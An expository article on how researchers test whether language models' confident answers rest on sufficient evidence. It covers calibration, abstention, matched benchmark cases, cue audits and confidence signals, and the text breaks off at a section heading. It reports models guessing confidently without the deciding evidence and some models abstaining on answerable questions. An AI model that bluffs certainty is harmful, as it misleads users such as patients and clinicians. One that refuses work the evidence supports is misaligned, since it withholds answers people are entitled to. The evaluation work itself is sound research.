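# Testing whether a language model's confident answers rest on adequate evidence

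## What it means for an answer to rest on adequate evidence

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and answers a question by continuing the text a user gives it. It will usually produce an answer even when that text lacks the information a person would need to work the answer out. An answer produced without the deciding document or test result can read just as fluently as one produced with it, and is occasionally correct. Comparing answers with the truth therefore does not show whether the model had good grounds for giving them. Researchers test for this mostly in medicine and in question answering over documents, where they can control exactly what the model sees.

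*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) includes the case of a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed meconium, a newborn's first stool. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, which a rectal biopsy confirms by showing that the bowel wall lacks certain nerve cells. Li, Shung and Stadie gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, different parts of the boy's file and asked it for a diagnosis ten times with each selection. Two of the ten answers were right when the model saw only the history. Four were right when it also saw the abdominal X-ray, which points to a blockage low in the bowel but doesn't identify the cause. With only ten samples, the difference between two and four could easily be due to chance. When the biopsy was added, all ten answers were right.

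In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and took the probability it placed on answering as its confidence. Its confidence was 0.96 with the history alone, 0.99 with the X-ray and 1.00 with the biopsy. It was almost as confident before the deciding biopsy result as after it, although four in five answers were wrong with the history alone and three in five with the X-ray. By contrast, the larger Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident under the same prompt on all three datasets in the study, so an evaluator has to measure whether each model is overconfident or underconfident.

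### Where evidence comes from, and the basic terms

The evidence for an answer can come from three sources. The user can put it in the prompt, as a document, an image or a lab result. The system around the model can fetch it, either by calling a tool or by running a search and adding the passages it finds to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Or the model can rely on memory, which is what it learned in training (papers often call this "parametric knowledge"). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, has separate benchmarks for supplied documents, images, search and memory, and averages the four scores into one. The average is useful for ranking models, but a model that is good at recall and bad at using supplied evidence can tie with one that has the opposite strengths.

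Evidence in a model's memory is hard to assess because nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The prompt held no evidence, and three different wrong answers suggest that the model's memory held none either.

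An *evidence state* is a question together with the evidence available to the model. The question with only the boy's history is one evidence state, and adding the biopsy makes another. The model's memory is the same in both, so if its answers improve by more than sampling noise would explain, the added evidence caused the improvement.

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 that a researcher reads from a model as its estimate that an answer is, or would be, correct. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a model will still be wrong 30% of the time at 70% confidence. The benefit is that its users know how often to expect an error. The *success rate*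 is the share of repeated sampled answers from one evidence state that are correct, which was 0.20 for the boy's history.

*Abstention* means declining to answer, saying that the evidence is insufficient, or asking for more. *Commitment* means giving a definite answer when abstention was possible. Hu and colleagues note that a model can express low confidence and still answer, because its policy for deciding when to answer favours responsiveness. An evaluator therefore needs to record both confidence and commitment.

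In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) test language models for premature closure, the medical term for committing to an answer too early. They removed the correct option from questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and told five models that they could abstain. The models still picked one of the remaining options 55 to 81% of the time. On open-ended health questions that lacked necessary context, the models gave guidance too soon in 73 to 96% of cases with no sign of danger, but in only 5 to 36% of urgent cases. Signs of danger apparently make these models cautious far more reliably than missing information does.

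A model can also be too cautious. If it always abstained, it would never commit too early, but it would be useless. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) describes a psychiatric benchmark that reveals each case step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 often committed to a diagnosis before there was enough evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom did, but it also held back in many cases where the evidence was sufficient.

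### Right answers and sufficient evidence

An answer can be right or wrong, and the evidence can be sufficient or insufficient, which gives four combinations. In the table, evidence is sufficient if a careful reader could derive an answer from it.

| | Sufficient evidence shown | Insufficient evidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The model sees the biopsy and names Hirschsprung disease. | The model sees only the history and names Hirschsprung disease anyway, by luck or with help from memory. |
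| **Wrong answer** | The file settles the question, but the model fails to put the facts together, or the file itself contains an error. | The model sees only the history and names some other disease. |

Accuracy, the usual benchmark score, counts correct answers without considering whether the evidence supports them. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the evidence settles 60 of them. A model that answers those 60 correctly and abstains on the rest scores 60. A second model with the same abilities guesses on the other 40, gets one in four right, and scores 70. It also gives users 30 false answers, which accuracy treats the same as abstentions. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn zero, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who tune models to such tests are tuning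 them to guess. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes hallucinations to next-word training as well as accuracy-based evaluation.

The lower left cell surprises people more. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined wrong answers that models gave even though the retrieved text was sufficient. Some came from failures to combine facts, for instance in questions that required several steps or arithmetic. In other cases, the text supported one answer and the benchmark's answer key gave another. They could not determine the cause of a substantial number of the errors.

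A text can conflict with the answer key simply because the text is out of date. The United States requires labels for nine food allergens, but sesame, the ninth, was only added in 2023. A careful reader of a page from 2022 would therefore answer eight. That answer is wrong today, but it rests on sufficient evidence as the table defines it. The model read the page correctly, so anyone investigating the error should check the page's age.

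### Two definitions of sufficient evidence

The table's definition comes from Joren and colleagues. They count a question Q and a context C as a sufficient pair exactly when some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of thing, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace. This definition is rather loose on its own, but their worked examples make it stricter. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

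This definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, or even that the context be true. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives two contexts for a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The first tells a story about a room at CERN and is labeled sufficient, as it would be even if the story were a myth. The second explains at length what a 404 error is, which is entirely on topic, but it is labeled insufficient because it never mentions a laboratory.

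Li and colleagues tie sufficiency to the model instead. For an evidence state x, they define

p*(x) = the probability that an answer sampled from this model in state x is correct,

and estimate it by the success rate over ten sampled answers. Sufficiency becomes a matter of degree, and the same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another. Averaged over the same MedQA test states, the success rate was 0.44 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.71 for Kimi K2.6.

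The definitions give different results when a model remembers something the context leaves out. One question in *Sufficient Context* asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played on the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the sitcom. A reader can't answer from the context alone, so Joren and colleagues would call it insufficient. But a model that remembers the sitcom's cast can answer correctly every time, so the same state is sufficient under the definition of Li and colleagues. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered correctly on insufficient context, from 35 to 62% of the time. They think memory explains most of that, though some of the questions were yes-or-no, which a model could get right half the time by guessing.

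Evidence can also be enough for a careful reader but not for a model. Li and colleagues used a question that asks, in a roundabout way, when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the US Senate. Three paragraphs together give the answer, January 2015. Qwen3.5-9B had all three in its prompt but had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and it was right in two answers out of ten.

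The choice of definition depends on its purpose. The careful-reader definition suits someone checking the material, such as a team that wants to know whether its search system fetched the right passages, or an auditor who wants every answer traceable to the file. It also works while the system is running, because a second model can judge whether the context is sufficient without knowing the correct answer. Rashtchian and Juan recommend running this check before the model answers and searching again if the context is insufficient. But a model that abstained whenever the context was labeled insufficient would lose all the correct answers it could have given from memory in those cases.

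The success-rate definition suits the decision whether a particular model should answer now or look for more evidence. Calculating the rate requires the correct answer, so it can be used to train or grade a confidence estimate but is not available when the model has to decide. Repeated sampling also exposes guesses only if they vary, because a model that names the same common disease whatever the file contains will have a success rate of 1.00 on every patient who has that disease. To catch consistent guesses, an evaluator has to change the evidence or compare patients whose files look alike but whose diagnoses differ.

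### Missing information and outcomes nobody can know yet

Low confidence can be appropriate for two different reasons. Before the biopsy, the boy's diagnosis is uncertain because a fact is missing, and a doctor can get it. Uncertainty that more information can reduce is called *epistemic*. Uncertainty that it cannot reduce is called *aleatoric*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin flip, for which a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and no further context or training data would improve on 50%. Because some questions are like this, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* predicts that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever the size of the model.

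The boundary between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is not always clear. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The release date varies by country, so the uncertainty is irreducible if the model must answer immediately, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation.

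Young (2026) proves this with a simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A single fair coin flip sets a hidden bit. Every record at site 1 shows that bit, while every record at site 0 is a new, independent coin flip. All the available data come from site 0, and the question is what a record at site 1 will show. A million more records from site 0 leave the chance of a correct answer at one half, whereas a single record from site 1 settles it. The result also holds when records at site 1 are wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty that more data could remove then starts at about half a bit, and by Young's bound ten records from site 1 bring it below a hundredth of a bit, while records from site 0 still don't reduce it.

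Whether more evidence would help depends on which evidence is meant. Some uncertainty is random, some can be resolved with more of the same data, and some can be resolved only with data from a different source. The boy's diagnosis is of the last kind, since a longer account of his history would not reveal what the biopsy does. Evaluators should record what further evidence the model could obtain in each test case, because a confidence of 0.5 looks the same for the coin as for a patient whose test result is still in the lab.

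### The order of work

An evaluator first builds cases that present the same question with more and with less evidence, then measures the model's confidence in each case and compares it with how often the answers are right. In a *removal test*, the evaluator takes away the item that settles the question and asks again. In a *full-information check*, the evaluator supplies the missing item afterwards to see whether the earlier answer and confidence stand. Adding irrelevant or false material shows how easily the model's confidence rises without good reason. The evaluator then traces whether the answer came from the passage the model cites or from its memory. The evaluator can use these results to set a rule for when the model should answer and when it should ask for missing evidence, such as a biopsy result.

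## Building matched cases with enough and too little evidence

Suppose a model abstains on 70 of 100 questions about unsolved mysteries and on 5 of 100 trivia questions. It may have recognised that nobody knows the answers to the mysteries, or it may have learned that questions written in that style usually go with "I don't know". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of how well models' internal activity reveals unanswerable questions, notes this flaw in two benchmarks of "known unknowns". Both take their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so a question's style reveals whether it is labelled answerable.

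Asking the same question with different evidence avoids the problem, because the question's style stays the same. Li and colleagues also built versions with partial evidence. They split each clinical file into history, physical examination, imaging and other tests, always showed the history, and added different combinations of the rest. A test with only complete and empty files would miss cases like the newborn's X-ray, which is useful but doesn't settle the diagnosis.

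The general-knowledge cases come from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Each chosen question needs three paragraphs, and the model received none, one, two or all three of them. Distractors, which are related paragraphs that don't help answer the question, replaced the missing ones. Every version except the bare question therefore had three paragraphs in shuffled order, so its length and layout did not indicate how many of the needed paragraphs it contained.

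### Deletion, substitution and question swap

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses a question about the director of the film *Parasite* to illustrate three ways of making evidence insufficient. Passage A names Bong Joon-ho as the director, Passage B gives his birth year (1969), and Passage C mentions an award the film won in 2019.

| Construction | Question | Passages | Is the evidence sufficient? | What else changes |
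|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | A, B | Yes: 1969 | – |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | A | No birth year | One passage instead of two |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | A, C | No birth year | The text of one passage |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | A, B | No birthplace | The wording of the question |

Each construction changes something besides sufficiency. Deletion makes the evidence shorter, so a program could spot the insufficient version by counting passages. Substitution keeps the count the same, but a passage brought in from elsewhere can look out of place. In this example, substitution also introduces a possible wrong answer, because passage C contains a year that a careless reader might give. A question swap leaves the passages unchanged, but the two cases then ask different questions.

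Deletion also fails if the remaining text contains the same information. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, studied this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. For each example sentence j they compute a Question Damage Score:

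D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need at least one word found only in example j.

In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Two questions need that word, so deleting the example makes both unanswerable. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles have at least one example whose deletion makes a question unanswerable. In the other seven, no single deletion does this, so an evaluator who deleted an example and expected the model to abstain would penalise correct answers.

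The score is approximate because it treats anything between two spaces as a word, and because in a language with many word endings a solver can sometimes reconstruct a missing form from a related one. Computer-generated problems avoid this. Majmudar and Filatova describe TreeCut, a set of arithmetic problems whose generator records how each quantity depends on the others, so an evaluator can prove that removing a particular relation makes a problem unsolvable. Olympiad puzzles are more realistic, but they are public, so a model may have memorized the solutions. Chen and colleagues took their deletion cases from NeoQA, a dataset built on invented news events, which no model can have learned about in training.

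The substitution cases come from two datasets of questions that require several passages. Each HotpotQA case has two altered versions, both of which replace one needed passage with a passage from an unrelated question. In one version, the new passage's title must share a word with the old one's. MuSiQue comes with its own unanswerable versions, in which the answer to one chosen reasoning step appears in none of the 20 passages. This guards against a second passage that happens to contain the deleted fact.

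For question swaps, SQuAD 2.0 has questions that people wrote about specific paragraphs that don't answer them. Chen and colleagues added a set based on Wikipedia articles created after July 2026. For each passage, a language model wrote one answerable question and up to two unanswerable ones, for instance by replacing a name in the question with one that isn't in the passage.

### Removing the correct option or the image

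In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can delete the correct option. Kim and Jung (2026) did this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions, and allowed the models to abstain. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The answer key gives 1:04, meaning one to four, but 15:60 is also an option and remains correct after 1:04 is deleted.

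Kim and Jung dropped 119 questions, 72 because another option could be correct and 47 because of errors in the answer key. They had ChatGPT and Gemini screen the questions but made the final decisions themselves. With the correct option deleted, GPT-5-mini picked one of the remaining options 20.2% of the time on the full set and 14.4% on the cleaned set. Kim and Jung also looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs with every option present. If the model picks a wrong option on one of these after the deletion, ignorance of the mathematics is an unlikely explanation.

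In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the rate of false answers on this kind of test ranged from 12% to 97.5% across eleven models. Deleting an option leaves the evidence in place. The toucan question still contains everything needed to calculate the ratio, and a model that does so has good grounds for rejecting the whole list. Option removal therefore tests whether a model will reject a bad list of answers, and a model could do well on it but still fail to notice that a document is missing.

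When a question is about an image, the evidence can be removed in several ways. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. For a question about a chest X-ray, the same-domain image could be another chest X-ray. The same-domain image gives the most realistic test, since hospitals do mix up files, but these cases are also the hardest to label. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 same-domain cases and 13 of 140 black-image cases. A wrong image can also happen to show what the question asks about, although an audit of 3,000 same-domain pairs found only two where this was plausible.

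Some questions can still be answered when an image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept, on average, 70 to 80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when given only the text. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about products in shopping livestreams, allows for this. For example, a photo can show that a shirt has long sleeves even if the video and product description are missing. Among the examples with missing sources and no conflicting evidence, 1,720 were still answerable and 242 were not. An evaluator who labeled all of these as having insufficient evidence would have been wrong about 88% of them.

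### Who decides whether the evidence is sufficient

Human annotation is the usual standard. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, chose it over an automatic rater for their study of fact-checking systems. They treated the evidence as sufficient if it included a complete set of passages that a benchmark's annotators had marked as settling the claim. Reusing such annotations requires no new labeling, but they can be wrong. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports incorrect labels in 26% of the instances examined, though the rate in the whole dataset may differ.

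Checking new cases takes a lot of work. Language models drafted the 3,182 EviBench examples, and Shan and colleagues had people verify all of them. The reviewers accepted 93.7% unchanged. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, eight annotators reviewed machine-written conversations and found a systematic defect in the lists of facts that counted as sufficient. After repairs, the final set left out 81 of the original 504 conversations. All eight annotators were co-authors, so the check was not independent.

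A large language model can do the rating instead. Joren and colleagues compared several automatic raters with human labels on 115 difficult cases, many of which included closely related but insufficient text. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label in 93.0% of cases with one worked example in its instructions, and in 87.0% without it. FLAMe, a smaller model built for rating, reached 87.8%. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context reached 80.9%, but this method requires knowing the answer.

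The 93.0% accuracy reflects eight errors in 115 cases, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 96%. It may also be lower on other material. When Joren and colleagues ran the rater on the answerable part of MuSiQue, it judged the context insufficient in 55.4% of cases, although the dataset's builders had included the supporting passages. Either many of these contexts lack a needed fact, or the rater is too strict with this kind of question. None of the 115 test cases came from MuSiQue, so the measured accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Before using a model as a rater, an evaluator should have people label a sample from the same dataset.

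Another approach is to combine several judgments. Kim and Jung use two screening models and have people resolve the doubtful cases. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) instead asks one model several times what information is missing, merges the replies into a single claim, and checks that claim against the context. With only passage A of the *Parasite* example, the claim would be that the text doesn't give Bong's year of birth, which is easy to verify. This method takes several model calls per case. Agreement between judgments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated calls to one model, or calls to models with similar training, can all make the same mistake.

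Repeated sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, takes many model calls. Their three datasets contain 4,330 evidence states, so ten answers for each state come to 43,300 graded answers per model. Ten answers still give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on each state, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the model is right half the time. An evaluator also has to repeat the sampling for every new model.

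The cheapest option per case is a small scoring program that runs on the evaluator's own computer. Chen and colleagues built one after finding that a scorer can do well on common test sets without judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

### An audit of unintended cues

Chen and colleagues used six datasets in which sufficient and insufficient cases come in groups, such as all the versions of one question or all the questions about one paragraph. A scorer gives each case a number, with higher numbers meaning that the evidence looks more sufficient. They then compare every sufficient case with every insufficient case in the same group:

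pairwise accuracy = (W + ½T) / N,

where N is the number of pairs, W the number in which the sufficient case gets the higher score, and T the number of ties. Suppose a sufficient case scores 0.8 and its two insufficient counterparts score 0.3 and 0.8. That is one win and one tie, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Comparing only within groups matters because a scorer could otherwise do well by giving high numbers to subjects whose questions are mostly answerable, even if it could not tell two versions of the same question apart.

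They applied this measure to four crude scorers, none of which checks whether the passages answer the question. The first counts the passages. The second and third are simple word-based classifiers, one using only the question and the other only the passages. The fourth measures word coverage. It calculates the share of the question's words that each passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and takes the lowest share in the set.

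| Dataset | Construction | Passage count | Question only | Passages only | Lowest word coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question swap | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.939 |
| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.489 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.941 |
| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.524 |
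| IIRC | Question and passages both vary | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.248 |

IIRC is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, each question with its own set of passages. A program that always prefers the larger set ranks 89.1% of IIRC pairs correctly without reading the passages. The low coverage score on IIRC is also a cue, since reversing the ranking would give 0.752. NeoQA shows that deleting passages need not make size a strong cue. Its evidence sets range from one to 120 passages, so after one is removed, a set's size is only a weak clue to whether it is sufficient.

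On HotpotQA, word coverage alone scores 0.941 because the typical distractor contains only 4.6% of the question's weighted words, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaces. The new Wikipedia set has a similar weakness because its unanswerable questions name something that the passage doesn't mention.

Word overlap exposes unanswerable questions much more easily when they are unrelated to the paragraph than when people write them about it. When Chen and colleagues paired SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs with unrelated questions, a count of shared words reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.993. It reached 0.573 against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same paragraph. A model could score almost perfectly on the unrelated questions just by recognising a change of subject.

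Chen and colleagues tried two ways of controlling for these cues. The first was to add the same passages to both sides of a pair. After 20 additions to each side, word coverage on HotpotQA fell from 0.941 to 0.510, because one of the added passages usually had the lowest coverage on both sides. But the added passages left other cues in place. The classifier given only the passages still scored 0.743, and on MuSiQue its score rose slightly, from 0.759 to 0.768.

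The second control kept only pairs that match on a given cue, such as IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages. This removes that cue completely but discards most of the data (414 of 3,653 IIRC pairs were left), and other differences can remain. For example, when Chen and colleagues matched NeoQA pairs on the number of supporting passages, the version with enough evidence still had fewer passages overall in 831 of the 832 remaining pairs.

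Their own scorer, RINSE, combines three measurements. The first divides the question into short overlapping pieces and checks whether each piece has a match in some passage. The second uses a small question-answering model to check whether any passage contains a phrase that looks like an answer. The third gives the question and the five most relevant passages to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and reads from the model's internal activity whether it treats the passages as sufficient together. RINSE corrects each measurement for the number of passages and adds the three with equal weights. With passage A alone, the part of the *Parasite* question about being born would have no good match, which should lower the first measurement.

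RINSE averaged 0.837 across the six datasets. The best earlier method averaged 0.746, and a frontier model, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 0.784 when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. On passages from real search systems, RINSE averaged 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.800. RINSE takes about 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

RINSE's lead over the frontier model is less secure than the averages suggest. The frontier model gave only yes-or-no labels, so it tied on 26 to 57% of pairs, and each tie counts as half. If 40% of pairs tie, a model that ranks all the others correctly scores only 0.80, so the frontier model might well have done better with graded answers. On IIRC, RINSE led 0.926 to 0.813 overall, but the two were level, at 0.773 and 0.774, on pairs with equal numbers of passages. On SQuAD 2.0, where people wrote the unanswerable questions to fit the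 paragraph, the frontier model led 0.799 to 0.684. RINSE is a good, inexpensive filter, but an evaluator who needs labels for subtle near-misses would do better with a strong model or people.

### Answerable controls and trivial strategies

A test set also needs questions that the model should answer. If every question is unanswerable, a model that always declines gets a perfect score. To catch this, an evaluator adds answerable questions and measures two things. *Sensitivity* is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and *specificity* is the share of answerable questions that it doesn't decline. Their sum minus one is known as Youden's J:

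J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A test set might contain 40 unanswerable questions that all ask about the future and use the word "will", and 40 answerable questions that never do.

| Strategy | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Always answer | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Decline 70% at random | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0 |
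| Judge the evidence, with some errors | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 |
| Decline if the question contains "will" | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |

J exposes the first three strategies but gives the "will" rule a perfect score, higher than that of the model that judges the evidence. No formula based on these counts could distinguish the rule from perfect judgment, because both produce the same answers on these questions, so the evaluator has to include questions on which the rule and the correct decision disagree. If half the answerable questions are reworded to contain "will" and half the unanswerable ones to avoid it, the rule declines 20 of the 40 questions in each group and its J falls to zero. The model that judges the evidence should stay near 0.7.

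In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) found this flaw in his own test sets, which combine unpredictable questions, such as whether Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days, with questions that the displayed data answer. In each of three subject areas, "will" appeared in all 72 unpredictable questions and in none of the 24 answerable ones.

He had trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, but it might only have learned to decline questions about the future. To tell these apart, he wrote 240 questions. They include 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and 54 unanswerable questions about the present or past, such as what number a die shows after someone has rolled and covered it. A rule of declining only questions about the future would get all 102 wrong. The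 trained model declined all 54 unanswerable questions and none of the 48 answerable ones, so it wasn't following that rule. It could still have been reacting to words like "fair", "hidden" and "covered", which often appear in the unanswerable questions.

Aggarwal also shows why an evaluator should calculate what trivial strategies would score before setting a target. He had planned to use the percentage of right decisions minus the percentage of wrong ones, with +42 as the score to beat. But his evaluation had 216 unanswerable and 72 answerable items, so a model that always declines would be right on 75% and wrong on 25%, scoring +50. J does not depend on the mix in this way because it measures each group separately.

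The answerable questions must offer the same chance to abstain as the unanswerable ones. Kim and Jung also tested their models on the original mathematics questions, but on those they required the models to pick an option. The results show that the models could do the mathematics, but not whether they would abstain too often on answerable questions. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by including "None of the above" both when the correct option is listed and when it has been removed. EviBench does the same on a larger scale, with 2,514 examples that a model should answer and 668 on which it should abstain, and reports both unnecessary and correct refusals.

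## Reading the model's confidence

After building the matched cases, the evaluator needs a number for the model's confidence in each one. Several methods give such a number, and they often disagree because they measure different things.

| Signal | How the evaluator gets it | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read the probability the model gave to its answer | Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours this answer over others |
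| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask "true or false?" and read the probability of "true" | Token probabilities | Whether the answer is correct |
| P(Sufficient) | Ask whether the evidence settles the answer and read the probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | Whether the evidence rules out other answers |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage or a verbal label | Text only | Whether the answer is correct, by the model's own report |
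| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count matching answers | Text only, many calls | How stable the answer is |
| Answer or abstain | Allow abstention and record the choice | Text only | Whether the model will commit under those instructions |
| Internal classifier | Train a classifier on the model's activations | The model's weights | Whether the question looks answerable |

### The probability of the answer

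A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token such as "2", so the evaluator can read how the model divided its probability among the options. The raw numbers are usually too extreme. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, corrects them with temperature scaling:

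confidence = the chosen option's probability in softmax(ℓ / T),

where ℓ is the list of scores the model gave the options, softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and T is a constant fitted on separate questions so that confidence matches accuracy. Suppose four options have scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1. Without the correction (T = 1), the first option gets 0.99. With T = 4.1, the value Kumaran used for GPT-4o on short factual questions, it gets 0.59.

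A free-text answer has several tokens. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) uses perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities).

Lower perplexity means more confidence. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a perplexity of 1.49. The inverse, which is always between 0 and 1, is 0.67. This measure can understate confidence because different wordings of the same answer split the probability. A model that is confident in the newborn's diagnosis but could write either "Hirschsprung disease" or "congenital megacolon" will appear unconfident in both.

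### Whether the answer is true and whether the evidence settles it

P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The evaluator shows the model the question and its proposed answer, offers "A. True" and "B. False", and takes the probability the model assigns to "A" as its confidence. For P(Sufficient), Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead ask whether the information provided is enough to conclude that the proposed answer, and no other, is correct (*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, 2026).

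An invented case shows how P(True) and P(Sufficient) can differ. A model is given the file of a 30-year-old woman who is tired and pale and has low haemoglobin. Asked for the cause, it answers iron deficiency, which is the most common cause and happens to be right. The file doesn't include her ferritin, a blood test that shows how much iron the body has stored. P(True) might be 0.85, but P(Sufficient) only 0.10, because nothing in the file rules out an inherited blood disorder or kidney disease. If 85 of 100 women with such a file have iron deficiency, the 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show that a test is missing. Once a very low ferritin result is added to the file, both numbers should be close to 1.

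Zhang and colleagues tested both signals on four older open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. In one game, the models guessed a city from clues given one at a time. Llama 3.1 70B guessed right 18.6% of the time. Averaged over the stages of the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 80 percentage points for P(True) and 5 for P(Sufficient). But on two sets of quiz questions whose clues pointed to a single answer from the start, agreement among samples had a smaller gap than P(Sufficient) in five of eight comparisons.

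P(Sufficient) is also sensitive to layout. When Zhang and colleagues condensed the clues of a twenty-questions game into a short summary, its average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.63 to 0.13, although accuracy across the models hardly changed. So an evaluator should compare scores only between cases with the same layout.

### Stated confidence, repeated answers and abstention

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Zhang and colleagues had models rate a proposed answer from 0 to 100, either immediately or after reasoning about it. Kumaran also used ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and converted each to a number between 0.05 and 0.95. Asking works with any model, but the ratings can bunch together so much that they carry no information. On one test, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 in 292 of 296 valid replies.

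To measure agreement, the evaluator samples answers as for the success rate but calculates the share that match each other, so the correct answer need not be known. Answers should count as matching if they mean the same thing. Suppose ten answers about the newborn consist of four of "Hirschsprung disease", two of "congenital megacolon" (the same disease), three of "intestinal atresia" and one of "meconium ileus". Hirschsprung disease gets a confidence of 0.4 under exact matching and 0.6 when answers are grouped by meaning.

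Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect hallucinations, summarises all the groups in one number:

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Here the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed. A second model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other, and its mistakes affect the result. Like the success rate, agreement can't expose a guess that never varies.

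The choice to answer or abstain is the signal closest to what a user will experience, but a single choice gives only a yes or a no unless the evaluator reads its probability, as Li and colleagues did. The abstention rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording, as well as on the evidence. In Kumaran's study, GPT-4o abstained on 72% of factual questions when the prompt warned that some had no correct option and urged caution, and on 35% without the warning.

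### Classifiers trained on internal activations

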